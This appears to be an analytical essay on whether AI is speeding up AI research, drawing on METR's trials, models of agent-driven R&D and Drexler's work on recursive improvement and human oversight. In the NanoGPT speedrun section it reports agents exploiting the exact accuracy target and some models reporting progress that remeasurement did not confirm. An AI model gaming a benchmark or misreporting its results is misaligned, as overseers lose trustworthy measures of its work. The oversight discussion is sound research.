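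METR's employees were cautious because of an earlier randomised trial, which ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, so they must have believed it was saving them roughly a fifth of their time.

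The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the 19% figure is now only of historical interest. The 40-point error in developers' estimates still matters, because METR knows of no other study that compared people's own estimates of the gain with their measured gain. Developers may have become better at estimating it since then, but no one has shown this.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Among those ten, AI cut task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among the 47 new developers, it cut task time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

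METR thinks these estimates are probably too low and calls them very weak evidence. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

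A trial that leaves out a few tasks that AI greatly speeds up can miss most of the gain. Suppose that a developer has nine tasks that each take 5 hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 47, or by 28%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured gain is zero.

Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. This problem will grow as agents improve, so trials that time single tasks may never again produce clear results.

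| Evidence | Whose work | What it measures | With AI, compared with before or without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub records, 2025 to mid-2026 | Software in general | Commits | About 14 times |
| Anthropic's records, 2024 to mid-2026 | Engineers at an AI company | Lines merged | 8 times |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | Research teams at an AI company | Output, self-reported | About 4 times |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | Technical workers in general | Speed, self-reported | 3 times |
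| The same survey | Technical workers in general | Value, self-reported | 1.4 to 2 times |
| METR's second trial, from August 2025 | Open-source developers | Speed on tasks, measured | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| METR's first trial, early 2025 | Open-source developers | Speed on tasks, measured | 0.84 times |

The trials used older AI, which explains part of the difference between the top and bottom of the table. But even among the figures from early 2026, those for output and speed are 3 or 4, while those for value are 2 or less. Only the two rows from Anthropic concern a company that builds leading AI models, and both describe people's output, not how fast AI improves.

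### Faster progress with more of everything

Anthropic points out that the time horizon of the leading models now doubles about every four months, compared with about seven months on the earlier trend. We would expect this if AI had made research faster.

However, the laboratories were also adding staff and chips quickly over much of the same period. The faster trend also seems to have started too early for AI to be its main cause. The horizon's doubling time is already a little over four months when the trend is fitted from 2023 onwards, and code per engineer at Anthropic didn't rise for about two of those years. AI may have become the main cause since then, but the horizon alone can't show whether it has.

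Capability is also a late signal, because a gain in research productivity becomes visible only once a company has trained a model that benefits from it (METR, 2026). If AI doubled the pace of research this summer, the models released this summer would not show it. Even when a later model does improve, someone has to work out how much of the improvement came from people and from larger training runs.

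### Easy improvements and hard ones

A single speedup multiplier may be the wrong way to describe agents that do research alone. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an algorithm to a tree whose apples are possible improvements. An agent is like a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the upper branches, while people can reach the whole tree at a higher cost per apple.

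Let h be the share of improvements within the agent's reach, x the money spent on people and y the money spent on agents. People find improvements at a rate p per dollar, and agents find those within their reach at a rate q. The share of improvements that remain on the tree is then

h e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) e^(−px)

The part with h stands for the low apples, which both people and agents pick. The rest stands for the high apples, where spending on agents makes no difference.

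Suppose agents can find 40% of the improvements, and find these ten times as fast per dollar as people do. Suppose also that people alone would find 63% of all improvements for $1 million.

| Money spent | Improvements found by people alone | Improvements found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 25% |
| $200,000 | 18% | 35% |
| $500,000 | 39% | 40% |
| $1 million | 63% | 40% |
| $2 million | 86% | 40% |

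The agents do much better than people on small budgets, but people overtake them at a little over $500,000. Replacing researchers on the basis of the first row alone would therefore be a mistake on any project with a large budget. Running the agents twice doesn't help much, because in the second run they mostly look for improvements they already found in the first.

The best plan is to spend money on agents until the next dollar would achieve more if spent on people, which in this example happens at about $180,000, and then to spend the rest on people. Using only people would cost about $230,000 more for the same result, whether the whole project costs $1 million or $10 million. The agents therefore provide a one-time gain and don't change the later pace of progress, much as in the laboratory that automated half of its tasks and then stopped.

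A better model raises h and gives progress another push. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release models often and people also use AI to help with their own research. If the tree is AI research itself, the robot grows taller by eating the apples. If improvements worth 10% of the tree enable the next model to find another 12%, each push is larger than the last, and progress can sustain itself without people. The pushes die out if the next model can find only another 8%. The outcome depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the reach of current agents.

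Examples from early 2026 fit the pattern of cheap but minor gains. Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on training a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy called the changes real but not ground-breaking. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do less well at the initial training of large models than at improving the instructions or software around a finished model, because testing a change to initial training is slow and expensive.

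They are unsure how much professional work an agent's push is equivalent to. As of March 2026, they estimate about a week in one passage and around a month in another.

The model may also understate how much agents contribute, because it assumes that a human discovery never brings new improvements within their reach. Someone who invents a new kind of AI model may make hundreds of small adjustments possible that an agent can find. If most breakthroughs have this effect, agents will keep getting new work, and their contribution will look more like a lasting speedup. The model also leaves out people who use AI to speed up discoveries that agents can't make on their own, which is how most researchers at AI companies now work.

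### A contest to train a small model quickly

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The chips and the required accuracy at predicting text are fixed, but contestants can change almost everything else. In a history of the contest, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, came out of the contest and is now used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

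The test measured each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more than the agent for the same money. In the apple-picking example, this would be a little over $500,000.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 24 hours on each of six records, which together cut training time by 9.8%. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record, and raised those estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six records. This gave about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. By the same method, all human work since 2024 came to about $250,000.

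Six AI models then worked alone, starting from the March 2026 record training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported progress, but METR found none when it repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1.5%, or a little over a second.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from exploiting the exact target, for example by stopping training as soon as a single check reached the required accuracy. GPT-5.5 found a better way to load data, which the maintainer admired, but most of its roughly 650 attempts were small variations on a few settings.

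These horizons depend heavily on the price of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contestants' estimates leave out most of the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas, and all of the work behind the published papers they drew on. The true price could well be above $2,500, in which case the agents did better than the main result suggests. If it were $10,000, people wouldn't have caught up with Opus 4.8 within the test's budget. But whatever the true price, a 1.5% gain is small compared with a 31-fold speedup.

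Other choices in the test also worked against the agents. They always had 32 chips available and ran many wasteful experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. The starting record already contained some improvements by AI, so fewer easy ones were left. The Decoder notes that the test left out newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But a contest with an exact score suits agents better than most research does, and METR can't rule out that some models had practised on this contest during training.

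Claude looks far stronger in Anthropic's own test of speeding up training code. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The apple-picking model explains both results, because Anthropic's starting code has a lot of room for improvement, whereas people had already been improving the contest's code for almost two years. AI research at a leading company is probably more like the contest, at least in the parts that its staff have worked on longest.

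Surprisingly, the human work needed for each 1% improvement in the contest barely changed as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In Jones's equation, this means β was near zero, so ideas were becoming hardly any harder to find and the returns to research were very high. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The finding also rests on a few memories and a language model's guesses, which aren't enough to overturn the evidence from other fields.

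### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues used the available numbers to estimate whether AI's contribution to research could already sustain an acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. They then trace an improvement once around the loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and that effort improves algorithms again.

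Across past models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Suppose that each point raises research effort by a fraction u. The returns to research, r, then determine how much the extra effort improves algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if

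r × u × 6.5 > 1

Cunningham and colleagues calculate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so r is 1 and the condition becomes u > 1/6.5, or about 15%. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by 15% (as a continuous growth rate), those 4.5 points double it, which is just enough to make the next doubling of efficiency as fast as the last.

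Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The company's feedback would therefore have been strong enough if switching to Opus 4.8 had made the company's research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual value of u, Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Since then, by the answers to Anthropic's poll, AI has made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

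u = ln(4)/16

or about 9% a point. The loop then has a strength of 0.56. If staff and chips stopped growing, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take about a third longer than the one before, ignoring duplicated effort. To reach the threshold over the same period, engineers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the factor of four is very likely too high, so their 9% estimate is generous. But the conclusion also depends on the other inputs. Each row below changes one input and keeps the rest the same.

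| Change | u needed | u estimated | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| AI made engineers 2 times as productive | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| People's work is only a third of research inputs | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Capability responds half as much to better algorithms | 31% | 9% | 0.28 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 13% | 9% | 0.64 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
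| The whole gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% | 1.13 |

The factor of 2 is the top of the range for value in METR's survey. The row on people's work corrects for research's need for compute as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that share also applies to research and stays constant, making people four times as productive multiplies research effort by the cube root of 4, about 1.6. This correction seems hard to avoid, and it alone would put the loop far below the threshold.

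If training compute stopped growing, better algorithms could raise capability less than 6.5 implies, because many past improvements helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme case, capability would stop rising until a company had more chips. But researchers may have found this kind of improvement because they expected bigger training runs every year. With a fixed number of chips, they would search for other kinds, and nobody knows how many there are.

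The rate of algorithmic progress is the input that could most easily reverse the conclusion. The threefold figure covers only the initial training of language models. Two estimates for the whole process of making a model, including later training, are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. With the tenfold figure, r is about 2.1, and even the 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If the productivity gain were a factor of 2 instead of 4, the loop would fall back to about 0.6. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, since OpenAI has increased its use of coding agents so quickly, and that would lower r.

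The average over 16 points can also be lower than the recent value of u. Cunningham and colleagues believe that u is increasing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If AI had made no difference over the first 8 points and quadrupled productivity over the next 8, the recent value would be 17%. The gain almost certainly wasn't that uneven, because people were already reporting some benefit in 2025, but u is probably above the average now.

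The paper also provides the inputs for a different estimate, based on what companies spend. According to research from 2023, one more point on the index is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more inference compute for the same AI. If companies divide their money sensibly, the effect on research effort is that percentage times inference's share of research spending. At a share of 10%, u would be 1.5% to 3%. For u to reach 15%, inference would need to be at least half of research spending. The 2023 research is old and compares different sets of tasks, and a company that has just started using agents heavily may be spending less on them than it should. Still, this approach doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity, and its result is well below 9%.

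The feedback is probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration. The two best-supported corrections, for exaggerated self-reports and for the cost of compute, both lower the estimate. Arguing the opposite requires either the highest available figure for algorithmic progress or a very steep recent rise in u. Tadepalli's model, in which progress accelerated in 49% of simulations, makes acceleration look more likely partly because it leaves out experimental compute. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

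### What laboratories could publish

The companies that build leading models could narrow these ranges considerably by publishing numbers they already have. Outside estimates of the training compute of models released since 2024 are uncertain. With the true figures, researchers could calculate whether algorithmic efficiency grows threefold or tenfold a year, which might decide the question. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the shares of research spending that go to people, experiments and inference, and for separate staff counts for researchers and engineers.

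Other useful data would take a little work to collect. Managers could estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help show how far AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine from past spending. METR also recommends asking managers, rather than researchers, how much more valuable their staff's work has become.

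The value of u is the hardest to obtain, because nearly every study compares AI with no AI, while the calculation requires the gain from one model to the next. A laboratory could measure this gain by giving a new model to some research teams, chosen at random, and an older one to the rest. If the models were only one point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a gain of 9% from one of 15%. That would be difficult, because the narrower of the two intervals in METR's second trial was 24 percentage points wide. Models five points apart would make the predicted gains much easier to distinguish, at about 1.5 and 2.2 times, but the laboratory would have to persuade some researchers to work for weeks with a model they had already stopped using.

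## What "asymptotically recursive improvement" can mean

Even an exact value for u would describe AI research as it is now, with people still doing many of the tasks. The phrase "asymptotically recursive improvement" refers to what happens to the loop as AI takes over more of those tasks. It comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

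### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler started from the tasks that make up AI research, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better architectures and designing chips. These tasks are loosely connected, and none requires a system that can do everything, so researchers can automate them one at a time with different tools. When he wrote, discussions of an intelligence explosion usually concerned a single AI system that would rewrite itself.

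By 2017, software was already searching for good training settings, better rules for adjusting a network during training, and new network designs. A system that builds AI is itself a product of research, so better tools help produce the next tools. The improvement is spread over many systems, and none of them has to modify itself. Drexler argues that putting everything inside one agent wouldn't simplify the problem, because the agent would still have to do all the same tasks.

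*Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), a blogger's review of the report, compares this with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. Drexler first described tiny machines that copy themselves. He later proposed factories that would help to build better factories, with no machine able to copy itself. His account of AI similarly keeps the loop of improvement without requiring any system to improve itself.

His argument that automation will extend to all of AI research starts from the assumption that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time. The AI research tasks that people still do are human tasks, so he concludes that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up those as well. The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption. Anyone who thinks that AI will never be good at choosing research questions already rejects it.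 The argument also includes no dates and no account of which tasks are hardest.

### Where the word appears

Drexler uses "asymptotically" 16 times from the abstract through section 37 of 40, not counting the table of contents, and doesn't define it in any of those places.

| Word that "asymptotically" qualifies | Uses | Where | What the expression describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 10 | Abstract, I.2, II.2.1, II.7, 4.3, 10.1, 22.2, 24.2, 24.6, 33.2 | Improvement of AI technology (7), automation of AI research (2), basic research (1) |
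| Comprehensive | 3 | Abstract, I.2, 4.3 | AI services, or the range of tasks they perform |
| Complete | 2 | I.3, 10.5 | Automation of AI research |
| Enabling | 1 | 10.2 | Automation that makes recursive improvement possible |

In mathematics, a curve is asymptotic to a line if the distance between them shrinks toward zero, usually without reaching it. "Asymptotically" makes sense with "complete" and "comprehensive", since a share of tasks can approach 100%, but less sense with "recursive", because a process seems either to feed back into itself or not.

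Drexler mentions technologies that "implement or approximate" recursive improvement, and elsewhere improvement that is "fully recursive". He seems to treat recursion as a matter of degree, with research being fully recursive when AI does all the work of improving AI. He lists automation "approaching the recursive regime" among the topics that need further study, so he doesn't claim to have worked out what happens before research becomes fully recursive.

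### Three readings

One possible meaning is that the automated share α tends to 1 without ever reaching it. The two uses with "complete" support the idea that α tends to 1, as does Drexler's argument that AI can take over any of the tasks of AI research and, in the limit, all of them. Nothing in his text supports the idea that α never reaches 1, since he calls full automation relatively distant rather than impossible.

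There would also have to be a reason why the share α keeps approaching 1 without ever reaching it. If AI research were a fixed list of sixty tasks and AI eventually took over each of them, α would reach 1 when AI took over the last one. For α to stay below 1 while still approaching it, people would have to keep a shrinking part of some tasks, or new human tasks would have to keep appearing. Both are plausible, given how much supervision work has appeared at AI companies.

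The phrase could instead mean that AI's share of the work in each improvement approaches 100%. Drexler comes close to this meaning when he writes that automation can raise "the yield of AI progress per unit of human effort" with no obvious bound. But that yield can stay the same while AI's share grows. Suppose each improvement takes people 10 hours of choosing and judging, while agents do work that would have taken people 90 hours. If the agents' contribution later grows to 990 hours' worth, and then 9,990, AI's share rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. People still spend 10 hours on each improvement, so the same staff produces improvements no faster.

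The yield rises only if the improvements become larger or the 10 hours shrink. If research tasks are complements, the human ceiling limits how large the improvements can get at any given α. The yield can rise without bound only if α also approaches 1.

A third possible meaning is that people keep choosing the goals, while AI does everything between one choice and the next. Drexler expects something like this, writing that as automation spreads, AI developers will move from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating results. However, he never applies "asymptotically" to this division of labour, so it is his view of the human role rather than the meaning of the phrase.

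How much this role would limit speed depends on what counts as a goal. In the invented laboratory, choosing questions and deciding what to do next took 100 of every 1,000 hours before AI. If people kept both tasks, α would stop at 0.9, and the human ceiling would be 10 at σ = 0. If people spent only 2 of every 1,000 hours setting a broad direction once a quarter, the ceiling would be 500.

The text best fits a combination of the three readings, in which AI's share of the technical work approaches 1, the human effort behind each improvement approaches zero, and people still choose the broad direction, which Drexler treats as separate from the technical work.

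### What the later essay changes

In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler no longer uses "asymptotically". He describes recursive improvement as already under way, because researchers use AI tools in research that improves those tools. People still connect the parts of this feedback loop, so it is not autonomous. Drexler now uses "recursive" to describe a process that gets stronger over time, whereas in 2019 he mostly used it to describe a limit.

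Drexler's examples are modest. Researchers once worked out by hand, for each family of models, the formulas for adjusting a model during training. Automating this dull, error-prone work let many more people build neural networks. Newer methods for choosing training settings often need about a tenth of the resources of a simple search through every combination. In both examples, tools make research easier, but neither shows that the overall pace of research keeps rising. Drexler also claims that "automation accelerates automation", but does not measure how strong the effect is.

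He agrees with the economists about bottlenecks. He writes that removing one brings only incremental change, while removing all of them would be a revolution.

Drexler is more confident about the end point in the essay than he was in the report. In 2019 he expected that fundamental innovations, and the choice of which options an automated search should consider, would depend on human insight for some time. He now calls the full automation of research tasks "a question of timelines, not outcomes", though he doesn't give a timeline.

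Drexler also gives general-purpose AI a larger role in the essay than in the report. The report emphasised many specialised services working together, whereas the essay describes language models writing code, using tools and helping to train other models. A better general model might take over several research tasks at once, so the human-only share could fall in jumps, though he expects capabilities to accumulate gradually.

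### A limit without a speed

All of this is compatible with fast or slow progress. Drexler says explicitly that his model requires no assumptions about how quickly AI takes over research tasks, or in what order. In slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he describes the transition under his model as "managed, potentially swift", and the transition led by a self-improving agent as "autonomous, abrupt".

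Two hypothetical paths, which do not come from Drexler, show how much "asymptotically" leaves unspecified. The human-only share starts at 1 on both. It halves every year on the first path and is 1/(1 + t) after t years on the second.

| Years | Human-only share if it halves every year | Human-only share if it is 1/(1 + t) | Human ceilings at σ = 0 | Human ceilings at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
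| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4 and 3 | 16 and 9 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/6 | 32 and 6 | 1,024 and 36 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | 1,024 and 11 | About 1 million and 121 |

Both paths are asymptotic, since α gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it. They are identical after one year, but after ten years one ceiling is 93 times the other at σ = 0 and almost 9,000 times the other at σ = 0.5. No laboratory would have enough AI labour to get near the largest of these ceilings, but the gap between the paths is already wide after five years.

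The paths also differ in whether they can sustain progress. With a fixed staff and enough AI labour, steady halving keeps algorithms improving at a steady rate. If the share is 1/(1 + t), the ceiling at σ = 0 rises by the same amount each year, which is a gain of 100% in the first year but only 10% in the tenth and 5% in the twentieth. With a fixed staff, growth in Jones's model would then fall towards zero, however close α came to 1.

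The human-only share can also halve slowly. At the rate Jones and Tonetti measured in American business, it halves about every 40 years. If that continued forever, automation of the economy would also be asymptotically complete.

Telling such paths apart requires knowing what fraction of the remaining human work AI takes over each year. On the halving path, the fraction is always 50%. On the other, it falls from 50% in the first year to 33% in the second and about 9% in the tenth. Anthropic's index covers only six months, which is too short to show whether the fraction is falling. Even the path of α would not be enough to determine whether research accelerates, because acceleration without full automation also requires AI labour to grow fast enough.

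### Does research have to wait for guidance?

The human-only share also gives little information about when people do their part. If every research cycle has to wait for a person, a few minutes of human work can delay each cycle by a day. Drexler therefore distinguishes three human roles. Participation means doing one of the steps in the research loop, which can delay the loop. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results to direct later research. Monitoring means watching what the systems do so that people can intervene if something looks unsafe.

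He argues that people can guide and monitor research from outside the loop. The research continues while they assess its results, and their feedback then helps train the research systems or determines which lines of work get more resources. Removing people from the individual steps could therefore speed up research without ending human control over it.

The argument covers only basic technology, such as algorithms, training methods and research tools, which can feed back into research without directly affecting the outside world. Drexler expects many applications to need extensive human involvement, but thinks this need not slow the basic research. Research and applications are harder to separate when a company sells the same language model that it uses to help build the next one, because a check intended for the product can then delay the research.

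People now mostly participate in the research, and agents at Anthropic and OpenAI often have to wait for an answer or a correction. Anthropic's review of what its agents have already done is closer to what Drexler has in mind, because the agents don't have to wait for its result.

Moving guidance outside the loop removes the waiting but can waste work. Suppose agents need one day for a research cycle and people need two days to review the result. If the agents wait for each review, ten cycles take 30 days. If they carry on without waiting, ten cycles take 10 days, as long as no review changes the direction of the work. Each time a review does change it, the two cycles run during that review are wasted.

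| How often a review changes the direction | Ten useful cycles if agents wait | Ten useful cycles if agents carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 days | 10 days |
| One time in five | 30 days | 14 days |
| Half the time | 30 days | 20 days |
| Every time | 30 days | 30 days |

Faster agents don't eliminate this delay. If their work took almost no time, ten useful cycles would take 20 days if the agents waited for each review, or 4 days if they kept working and one review in five changed the direction. Human review still limits the pace, as in Amdahl's law, but only in proportion to how often it changes the direction. The wasted cycles also use experimental compute, so a company would probably still wait for a person's decision before starting a large training run.

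Drexler's argument is therefore strongest where people rarely need to correct the research. As long as people are better than AI at choosing questions, they will probably correct the research often enough to slow it significantly. If AI catches up, guiding the research will take little time, but that guidance will also contribute less.

Drexler suggests two ways to reduce the need for human advice. The first is to let every copy of an AI system learn from advice given to any of them. If 1,000 agents all meet the same 100 difficult situations, and a person needs ten minutes to advise on each, advising every agent separately would take nearly 17,000 hours, while advising once per situation would take about 17. The second is to train a model to predict what people would approve of, so that agents ask a person only when its prediction is uncertain and the matter seems important. Both methods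 should work well for recurring problems. They will help less with choosing a new research direction, because there may be no earlier answer to learn from.

### Gradual automation and its critics

Drexler expects AI research to be automated gradually because weaker AI systems come before stronger ones. Developers will know how to use the weaker systems and will apply them to particular research tasks long before any system could do the whole job, so he sees no need for a sudden breakthrough. "Gradual" here means in small steps, which can still come quickly, and he warns that AI capabilities may advance surprisingly fast.

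Drexler also thinks that leaving the large decisions to people causes little delay. In his examples from war and finance, a machine has to guide a missile or make a trade faster than any person could, but strategy depends more on the quality of decisions than on their speed. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also propose excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one. He adds that senior decision-makers will want to keep their authority anyway.

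When a person picks quickly from a list of good research projects, the choice does no harm, but it adds little to what the AI has already worked out. Choosing carefully takes longer, and the extra time probably grows as the research becomes harder for people to follow.

*Drexler on AI Risk* leaves open whether human oversight is compatible with rapid development, partly because it is unclear what to compare it with. An agent that often asks for approval would also be slow. In the review's example, AI searches for a cure for cancer while people check each part of the plan. The checks might delay a cure by hours or by months, and the review suggests that most people would accept this in return for lower risk.

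This doesn't refute Drexler's claim about basic research, since a cancer cure is an application. But it does show that how much a check slows work depends on the length of the cycle it interrupts. A two-day check adds about 1% to a six-month project but triples a one-day cycle. The same oversight could therefore seriously limit the speed of research as AI gets faster, even if people never spend more time on it.

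The reviewer raises another concern that applies directly to basic research. People develop systems faster when they can follow how the parts communicate, but AI might develop them even faster if it didn't have to keep them understandable. Drexler thinks that transparency and control need not slow progress, partly because separate components are easier to test and combine. The reviewer replies that the novelty of the situation is a reason to distrust extrapolation from ordinary software practice. Neither has measurements of the difference in speed. If the difference is large, competition would give companies a reason to abandon research that people can follow well enough to guide.
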